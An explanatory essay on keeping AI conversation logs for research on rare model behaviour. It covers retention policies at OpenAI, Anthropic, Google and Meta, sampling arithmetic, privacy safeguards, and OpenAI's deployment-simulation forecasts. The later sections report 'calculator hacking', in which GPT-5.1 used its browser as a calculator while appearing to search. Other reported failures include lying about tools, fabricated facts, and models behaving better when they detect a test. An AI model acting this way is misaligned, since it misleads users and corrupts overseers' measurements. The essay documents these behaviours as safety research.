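# Keeping and Sharing AI Conversation Logs for Long-Term Research on Model Behaviour

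## Conversation logs and the difficulty of studying rare behaviour

A conversation log is the stored record of an exchange between a user and an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude. It contains the text from both sides and usually other data, such as the date, the model version and any outside tools the model called. A few AI companies hold most of these logs. People discuss their health, jobs and families with these models, so the companies keep the logs private, and they often delete them after a fixed time, called the retention period.

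Researchers want the logs because tests only approximate what models do in ordinary use. The gap is widest for rare behaviour, which occurs in a very small share of conversations, for example fewer than one in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but it occurs about 10,000 times a day in a model that processes a billion queries daily.

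### What a log holds

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open technical standard for recording calls to AI models, illustrates what a full record can contain. It has fields for the messages, the system prompt (standing instructions from the company or an app developer that precede the user's first message), the tools available to the model and the calls it made to them. Other fields hold settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The standard also records the model the software requested ("gpt-4") separately from the one that answered ("gpt-4-0613"). The fields for messages and system prompts are opt-in and carry a warning that they may hold sensitive information, so software that follows the defaults records the settings but not the text of the conversation.

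How much of a conversation log a later researcher needs depends on the behaviour being studied. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe "calculator hacking", a habit that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Someone reading only the visible reply could easily miss this, but the tool call shows it.

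For other faults, the important field is the hidden reasoning, the text that many recent models produce before they answer and that companies generally do not release in raw form. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a second model to grade replies for misbehaviour, with and without access to the reasoning, and compared the resulting rates with those in OpenAI's real traffic. On average, removing the reasoning made the estimates only slightly worse, but the error roughly tripled for "concealed uncertainty", where a model does not reveal its uncertainty.

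Routine metadata, such as sampling settings and dates, also matters. *RAW* (2026) compares two public collections of logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration site where visitors could change the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, but the released data omit this setting. A garbled reply might therefore reflect a fault in the model or a high temperature. The release also omits dates and user identifiers, while WildChat includes all three. Dates are useful even when the model version is known, because Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during that time.

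User identifiers let a researcher tell whether forty strange conversations came from forty people or from one person repeating the same trick, but they also create a privacy risk. *WildChat* (2024) reports that the project scrambled users' internet addresses before release, but that researchers could still link one person's conversations through the scrambled address and browser details.

Some of what shaped a reply may lie outside the log. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that some commercial models adapt to a user's past interactions, so the cause of an odd answer may be in a different conversation. When a model works as an agent, editing files and sending network requests over hundreds of steps, its behaviour also depends on what those files contained at the time. Williams and colleagues could make replays of coding sessions realistic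 partly because they had the code as it stood at the relevant moment, which a later researcher with only the transcript would lack.

### When the model is gone

A researcher who finds a strange reply will want to give the same model the same prompt again, but there is often little time to do so. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, GPT-5 and o3 will stop accepting requests through the standard API, the interface that outside programs use, on 11 December 2026. GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, will follow on 1 April 2027, less than seventeen months after the date on its snapshot. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but everyone else who wants to study calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 will have to work from records.

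Model retirement already affects published research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, audited 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its maker had since marked for retirement or withdrawn, and 34.3% on at least one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, so often nobody can tell exactly which model produced a result. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports a similar problem in biomedicine, where 41.6% of 8,931 mentions concerned a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the publication of the paper that mentioned it.

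*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every model it releases, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore run retired models again, but the commitment gives outsiders no access to them. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Under *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model remains available to paying users, and by request on the API. Anthropic does not commit to doing the same for other models.

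Even a model that is still running may give different answers to the same prompt. Temperature adds randomness by design, and setting it to zero does not remove all of the variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that one reason is batching. A server processes each prompt together with other people's prompts, and a change in batch size can change the order of the arithmetic, which occasionally changes the answer. Williams and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. Some misbehaviour rates differed considerably from those in live use because the replay environment did not match the real one.

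A log and the model that produced it are most useful together. A researcher with both can send the same prompt a thousand times and learn whether a strange reply in the log was a one-in-a-thousand accident or the model's usual response. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The log alone contains only one reply to the prompt, which shows that the behaviour was possible but gives little evidence of how likely it was. A researcher who has only the model doesn't know which prompt to send.

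### Four safeguards

De-identification means removing names, account numbers and similar details from a log. Someone may still be able to work out who the log is about, which is called re-identification. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, reports that research since the mid-1990s has shown that removing identifiers is not enough, contrary to what people had thought for decades. Logs seem especially hard to de-identify because the identifying details are often part of the story a user tells, not in a single field that can be blanked out.

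A secure enclave is a controlled physical or virtual workspace where approved researchers can use sensitive records but cannot take them away. Disclosure review checks every result for privacy risk before it leaves the place that holds the data. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that agencies set up a board, including legal and technical privacy experts, to decide on data releases.

Consent is the user's agreement to a particular use of the log. Under European law, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The requirement that consent be specific is hard to meet here, because a researcher looking for behaviour that nobody has yet described cannot easily tell the user what the log will be used for.

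### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a share *p* of its conversations, and a researcher draws *n* conversations at random. The chance that none of them shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the researcher needs that figure to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) must be about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Hence

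*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

A researcher needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same relation to a sample of 100,000 conversations and find that the true rate must be about 0.003% for the same chance. If 300,000 conversations contain no case, the researcher can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but a popular chatbot has so many conversations that it could still produce a great many cases.

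These are minimum figures. They assume that the conversations are an independent random sample and that someone recognises the case when it appears. A single case is also weak evidence, since it could be a joke, a role-play or a corrupted record. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of at least ten cases at a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs nearly 1.6 million conversations. Williams and colleagues observe that even a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance is a little under 10%.

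Jones and colleagues partly get around this problem. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test set, look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger, and extrapolate. Forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. But the method works only if the model can still be run, the test prompts resemble real use, and someone has already defined the behaviour. It could have estimated how often calculator hacking would occur, but only after someone had noticed the behaviour by other means.

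### What a minimum group size hides

People commonly study private logs through aggregate queries, which run a question over many logs and return only categories and counts. Anthropic (2026) let outside groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each in this way. Such systems often set a minimum group size and withhold results for categories with fewer users or conversations, because a category containing only three people may identify them.

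The behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 should occur 2.5 times in 250,000 conversations. If the minimum for appearing in the results is 50 conversations, this behaviour will be left out, along with everything else with a rate below about 1 in 5,000. The figure of 50 is hypothetical, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) uses the same number as an example of a cutoff.

| Rate of the behaviour | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | Expected cases in 250,000 | Appears with a minimum of 50? |
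|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 50 | About half the time |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 | No |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.025 | No |

Calculator hacking would have passed. Williams and colleagues measured it at 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, or about 88 cases in 250,000, which is common for a newly discovered fault.

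More data helps, but a study needs 5 million conversations to expect 50 cases of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000, and those cases must also end up in the same category. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the forerunner of the tool in Anthropic's study. This earlier system typically grouped conversations by topic, so it would not group 50 instances of one odd behaviour scattered over tax returns, poems and Python scripts unless someone had asked about the behaviour directly. It also required a minimum number of separate accounts, so 50 cases from one user would not qualify. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, their tool is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

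Differential privacy has much the same effect because it mathematically guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any published result only slightly. An event that happened to only one person therefore cannot noticeably affect the published results.

These limits do not apply to Anthropic in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic used Clio for its own safety work, it turned off the minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorised staff could trace results to individual accounts. Those staff could therefore find rare cases.

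### Why someone still has to read

Searching the logs with software would not fully protect privacy, because people would still have to read the flagged conversations to find the real cases. When a behaviour is rare, even a very good detector mostly flags conversations without it. Suppose an archive holds 10 million logs, of which 100 contain the behaviour. A detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would find 90 of the 100, but it would also flag about 10,000 other conversations. Under 1% of the flagged conversations would contain the behaviour.

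Someone has to review the flagged conversations. At five minutes each, this would take about 840 hours, and nearly all of them would contain nothing of interest. A second detector with the same error rates would leave 81 true cases and about 10 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, but they probably would not be. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Such mistakes come from what the text looks like, so a second model may well make them too.

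The 90% figure is hard to check. The ten cases the detector missed are among almost 10 million unflagged logs, a rate of one in a million. By the rule above, someone would need to read about 3 million of those logs for a good chance of finding a missed case.

False alarms also distort the results of aggregate queries. If researchers run the same detector over 250,000 conversations to find a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000, it flags two or three true cases and about 250 false ones. The category then exceeds a minimum size of 50, and the published rate is 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate, even though almost all the flagged cases are mistakes. Anthropic says misleading categories are hard to catch in its own tool because no one can read the underlying conversations.

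Privacy rules based on group size suppress the records that are most useful for studying anomalies, which are also the ones a person most needs to read in full. This conflict between privacy and research is less sharp when the model does something unusual but the user reveals nothing unusual or embarrassing. For example, a model can go badly wrong in a routine conversation about spreadsheet formulas. A minimum group size treats that log the same as one in which the model went wrong while a user was describing a rare illness. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the logs, or a reviewer has to at least consider more than the group size.

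## What AI companies keep, for how long, and who may read it

Researchers can study only the logs that still exist, so the evidence about model behaviour depends first on the retention rules of a few companies. The table below compares the published rules for consumer accounts on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, using Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as they stood on the dates shown. The periods for temporary Claude and Gemini chats come from Dellinger's *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (2026).

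| | Claude (10 July 2026) | ChatGPT (21 June and 11 October 2026) | Gemini (10 August 2026, with the November change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat left in the user's history | No fixed period | Until the user or a workspace rule deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for security, law and de-identified copies | Reviewed chats remain; a separate policy sets the timing for the rest |
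| Temporary chats, or history off | 30 days by default | Up to 30 days | About 2 months, up from 72 hours |
| If the user allows training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period | No separate period |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Longer if security or law requires, with no figure | Up to 3 years |
| Chats attached to feedback | 5 years | No figure; OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Up to 3 years |
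| Who may read | Anthropic reserves the right to human review | Authorised staff and outside contractors | Reviewers at Google and at outside firms |
| Business customers | Separate commercial terms | No training by default; the organisation can set retention | The organisation's administrator controls retention |

How long an ordinary chat is kept depends more on the user than on the company. OpenAI keeps a regular ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, so someone who never deletes conversations leaves a record going back years. Google deletes a Gemini chat after 18 months unless the user chooses another setting.

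Anthropic's rule is less clear. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) refers to an "existing 30-day data retention period" for people who refuse training. A later Anthropic help page counts the 30 days from when a user deletes a chat and gives no figure for chats that are not deleted, which suggests that the period begins only at deletion.

Letting users decide which conversations to delete skews the logs that remain. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and users delete 60% of those conversations, perhaps because they were upsetting, but only 10% of the rest. The rate in the remaining logs would be about 1 in 22,500, less than half the true rate. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know how many conversations of each kind users had deleted.

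### Which chats last longer

In 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The longer period covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. Anthropic keeps de-identified copies of these chats in its training pipelines. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but the deletion does not affect models it has already trained or training runs in progress.

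Other exceptions apply whether or not the user allows their chats to be used for training. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety classifiers' scores for up to seven. It could therefore hold a score for about five years after deleting the conversation that produced it. Such a score is weak evidence, because nobody can check whether it was a false alarm without the text.

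Feedback also extends retention. Anthropic keeps data associated with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or bug report for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. When users who have turned off chat saving send feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their conversation as context. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks either thumb, even if the user has opted out of training.

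These rules preserve conversations in which the user may have done something wrong or chose to comment. If a model goes wrong while helping with a spreadsheet formula, neither rule applies unless the user notices. For instance, GPT-5.1 users would rarely have had reason to complain about calculator hacking, because the visible reply looked normal.

### Google's change of November 2026

Until November 2026, one Gemini setting, Keep Activity, controlled both whether Google saved a user's chats in their history and whether it trained on them. Google is now separating these two choices, so users will be able to keep their history while refusing training (McNeal, *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, 2026). The update is due to reach users worldwide within weeks of the announcement.

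The same update lengthens the shortest retention period a user can choose. Google used to keep chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity was off. On 16 November it changed its privacy page to state that, with history off, "future chats will still be saved for around 2 months". Google says it keeps these chats to reply to the user, process feedback, and protect the company, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. It presented the longer period as a safety measure for a time when AI systems are getting smarter. When Dellinger asked why, Google declined to comment and pointed to its blog post.

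Human reviewers could already read some of these chats under the August rules, so the main difference is that they now have about 20 times as long to do it. According to the Ukrainian news report *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026), Google did not answer a question about whether access or review would change. According to the same report, both new settings will initially be off for people who had turned Keep Activity off, and people who had it on will keep their history.

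Three days is barely long enough to investigate an outage. Two months would let Google investigate a fault that users report within a few weeks, but is far too short for problems that researchers recognise only after a model has been in use for a year. The separate training setting may matter more for long-term research, because people can now refuse training without giving up their history, so more chats may be kept for 18 months. It is less clear what Google could do with those chats. Studying a model's misbehaviour arguably helps to protect the public, but people who have just refused training might not expect their chats to be used for it.

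### Two studies of company policies

Two academic studies extend the comparison to Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The Stanford researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents. They also opened new accounts to find policies that appear only during sign-up or in the settings. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law.

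All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training. Most let users opt out, but others did not. King and colleagues also found that the rules were scattered and that the documents often lacked essential information. OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate policies.

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies, settings screens and in-app warnings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek, using material collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Looking beyond the policies matters because some of the most important details appear only in help pages or on-screen prompts. Where documents were unclear or contradicted one another, Christakis recorded the ambiguity as a finding instead of guessing.

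All five providers trained on consumer chats by default, and all reserved the right to have people read them. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis describes Anthropic as the last major provider to adopt default training, in September 2025. Anthropic presents training as a choice that every user has to make. Both descriptions are defensible, because a user who clicks through the sign-up screen has technically made a choice, even if they left the default in place.

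Christakis recommends that companies separate history, retention and training. People could then save their conversations without contributing them to a model, as Google's November update allows, and their choice about training would not change how long a company keeps the conversations. Anthropic still ties its five-year retention period to training, so users who would happily leave a conversation to researchers but don't want it used to train a model cannot choose that.

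Policies can show what a company allows itself to do, but not how often it does it. Christakis states that the study does not audit how providers handle data inside their systems. The documents in both studies do not show how many logs each company holds, what share of users have opted out of training, which details survive de-identification, or whether deletion reaches every backup on time. A researcher planning an archive would need this information to know whether 300,000 usable conversations exist for a given model.

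### Who reads the chats

Google describes its human review in some detail. Trained reviewers, some at outside firms, look at a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside firm, but the stored record can include the user's language, device type and location. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Of the five services Christakis examined, only Gemini's interface warned people not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

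For research on model behaviour, this could be one of the more useful collections any company holds, because a person has already judged each reply. Its value depends on how Google picks the subset. Researchers could estimate how often faults occur from a random sample, but not from chats that software had already marked as suspicious. For rare behaviour, the random sample would have to be very large.

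OpenAI also pays outside contractors to read conversations. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which obtained instruction manuals, Slack messages and real user transcripts. The contractors check whether ChatGPT answered the question and whether its reply was condescending, sycophantic or full of emojis. They also check that it does not write as if it were a person, for example "as a chef, I like to...". One reviewer described the work as very rote and said that the instructions often changed and sometimes conflicted. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

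OpenAI removes identifying information before contractors see the chats, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that some sensitive details get through. The contractors reportedly also received a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which could include past prompts, hobbies, background and possibly location. OpenAI promises to share only the minimum content that its service providers need. It is unclear whether a contractor counting emojis needs this summary, though a reviewer may be unable to judge a personalised reply without it. Later researchers would want the summary for the same reason, but its details could identify the user.

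Project Lily shows that a company willing to pay for it can have private conversations read at scale. But reviewers mostly find what their instructions tell them to look for. Project Lily's reviewers check accuracy only for obvious mistakes, and separate teams look for threats of harm. These reviewers would probably pass a reply that concealed the model's uncertainty, as long as the tone was right.

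The episode also shows that a company's policy may leave out details of how it handles conversations. OpenAI's policy discloses that authorised staff and service providers may see users' content to improve its models, but the scale of the review, the reviewers' criteria and the memory summaries became public only because 404 Media obtained internal records.

### Retention rules as a basis for research

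Suppose a conversation in January 2026 contains a fault that nobody recognises until January 2029. If it took place in ChatGPT and the user had not deleted it, OpenAI would still have it. At Gemini's default setting, Google would have deleted it in mid-2027 unless a reviewer had read it, and the reviewed copy would be at or near its three-year limit. Anthropic might have a de-identified copy if the user had allowed training and had not deleted the chat, but it might also have discarded that copy years earlier, because it keeps such copies for at most five years.

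Almost every period in the table is an upper limit, stating how long a company may keep something or how soon it will delete it. The companies set these limits to suit training, safety and legal duties. None of the rules commits a company to preserving a log for anyone else's use. Google lengthened one of its periods twentyfold in a single update, and a company could shorten one just as easily if storage became expensive or the logs became a legal liability.

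A court can require a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as when OpenAI had to retain chats that users had deleted. European law, however, limits how long companies may store personal data.

The rules leave some room for research. Anthropic reserves the right to keep de-identified or anonymised data for longer for research or statistical purposes. OpenAI's 30-day rule does not cover chats it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Neither company gives an end date for these copies on its help page, so they may be kept longer than any other records.

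De-identified copies of chats may be poor research records. Separating a chat from its account can hide whether several odd conversations came from the same person, and filtering out sensitive details can remove the passage that explains why the model replied as it did. Some fields that researchers need may survive, since Google lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects from Gemini, but its retention rules do not give a separate period for them. De-identification can also make it harder for users to have their data deleted. Once a company has cut the link to an account, it may no longer be able to find the copy a user wants deleted, even if someone else could still re-identify the person.

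Business use is a larger gap. Anthropic's consumer rules do not cover Claude for Work, its government and education services, or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. In a managed ChatGPT workspace, the employer can set its own retention rules, and staff on the Business and Enterprise plans cannot export their own data. Google warns people with work or school accounts that they may be unable to see how long it keeps their chats. Much of models' work as agents presumably takes place under business terms, so an archive built from consumer logs would contain relatively little of it. To fill the gap, researchers would have to negotiate with many employers as well as a few AI companies.

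Longer retention would help researchers, but many users would oppose it. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. The same article cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. A person who has left three years of conversations in ChatGPT may not have thought about it, so leaving them there shouldn't count as agreement to preserve them.

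### Chats the provider cannot read

Some conversations will never reach an archive because the company cannot read them. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a text-only mode for talking to its Meta AI model in WhatsApp and in the separate Meta AI app. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it differs from the temporary modes of other chatbots. OpenAI can read a temporary ChatGPT conversation and promises to delete it within a certain time. Meta designed Incognito Chat so that neither its staff nor its ordinary servers can ever read the text.

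Ordinary end-to-end encryption works because only the two people in a conversation have the keys. That is not possible when one party is a large model that needs a data centre to run. Meta therefore runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the administrators who operate it. The process has four main steps:

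1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows who the user is but cannot read the message, while Meta receives the encrypted message without the user's identity.
2. The phone asks the server's hardware for cryptographic proof that it is running the exact code that Meta has publicly logged. If the proof does not match, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only the isolated environment shares. The environment decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the reply.
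4. The environment erases the data from memory without writing anything to disk. Once the user leaves the chat, Meta AI loses the conversation.

Independent auditors have examined much of this system. Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed those eight before launch. NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier feature that uses the same technology to summarise messages. It confirmed from the source code that the service kept no data, but noted that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together. Christakis and Swire did not test the system, and they point out that researchers have broken into similar hardware. The protection is strong but depends on the chips, the code and the relay working as intended.

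Almost nothing from these chats is available for later research. Meta has no log to analyse, donate or hand to a court, and a person can review a message only if the user reports it. Users could copy the text before closing the chat, but the copy would probably lack the model version, settings and hidden reasoning, and nobody could check it against an original. If a user claimed that the model had given dangerous advice, Meta would have no record to confirm or dispute it.

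The missing conversations are unlikely to be typical. People have most reason to choose such a mode when they want to discuss an illness, a legal problem or a crisis at home, and a model's mistakes may do most harm in those conversations. An archive without them could therefore make a model look safer than it is. Automated moderation continues inside Meta's isolated environment, and in principle the same software could count how often a fault occurs and release only the total. But it could count only faults that someone had already defined, and releasing the total would create a way for data to leave a system that Meta designed to prevent this.

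A company could protect sensitive conversations without erasing all of them. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, strict limits on retention, and very little human access. Unlike Incognito Chat, it could remember a user from one conversation to the next, so the company would have to store some data. Christakis and Swire describe the proposal as also allowing human review in narrow cases if the user consents. Researchers could then ask a user for permission to study a conversation before the company deleted it.

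## What companies have found in their own logs

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published studies of misbehaviour in their own traffic. They had samples of a million conversations or more, and OpenAI's graders could read the models' hidden reasoning. But the companies have measured little that occurs less often than a few times in 100,000 conversations, and nobody outside the companies can check the records.

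### How deployment simulation works

AI companies usually test a new model on prompts that staff wrote or selected because they are difficult. Such tests can show that a model is capable of failing, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message, discarding everything after it.
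2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.
3. Software audits the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model counts each listed kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of replies that show it becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's live conversations and compare the results.

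The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, so it may miss faults that build up as a user and a model respond to each other. Early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study covers about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They involve four releases, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and over half come from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic. The grader checked for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine covered forms of deception, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

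Tests that use real conversations are also harder for a model to detect, and models may behave better when they detect one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure for conventional tests was at least 98.9%, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

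OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some categories are about a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the outcome. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

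The table shows some of these rates, in cases per 100,000 replies. The release-day forecasts come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model. The card gives exact numbers only for forbidden content.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Release-day forecast for GPT-5.4 | Revised forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
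| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of the simulation against the assumption that nothing would change. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and the behaviour then appears *K* times in *N* replies, the forecast's score is

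−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

A lower score means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test gave no evidence that the simulation is the better method. The average depended heavily on a few categories. The simulation did badly on fabricated facts, where GPT-5.2's rate predicted the outcome well, and very well on lying about tools, where the rate had tripled. Those two results almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the rest of the shortfall.

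The simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of them. But the researchers could identify those categories only after release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do poorly on them.

They also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's usual test set of real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Among forbidden-content categories with large changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where it had prompted no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation would be correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, a much smaller advantage.

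OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March set did not clearly beat either the no-change forecast or Challenging Prompts in the formal tests.

The early forecasts in the system card could mislead. OpenAI estimated a lower rate for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2 in 8 of the 11 categories of forbidden content, but in live use GPT-5.4 had the higher rate in 8 of the 11. OpenAI had expected live rates to be lower than forecast because other safety systems would stop some bad replies, yet the measured rates were higher than forecast in 10 of the 11 categories. The card and the later paper give somewhat different figures for GPT-5.2, so small gaps mean little. The gap is harder to dismiss for emotional reliance,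 where a model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way. The forecast was 9.6 per 100,000, and the measured rate was 32.1.

OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for very large increases, and an error of this size may be tolerable for that purpose. It would be less tolerable for deciding whether a model is safer than the one it replaces.

### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. In this behaviour, called calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while appearing to search the web. Users could wrongly believe that an answer was based on a web search.

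The researchers classify this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do whatever scores well in training, even if its trainers wanted something else. They do not identify the reward that led GPT-5.1 to behave this way. The system card lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that citations were involved but does not explain the cause.

To test whether deployment simulation could have caught calculator hacking, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the openings of conversations that users had held with GPT-5. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's replies did not show it, but GPT-5's users had asked the kinds of questions that triggered it. When GPT-5.1 answered them, the auditing software identified calculator hacking as a new behaviour. An archive of old conversations can therefore help reveal faults that do not appear in it, provided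 that researchers can run the new model on those conversations.

The researchers ran this test after GPT-5.1 was already in use, although OpenAI writes in one passage that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". They concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour if OpenAI had run it earlier. Calculator hacking was also relatively easy to find for a rare behaviour, because its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

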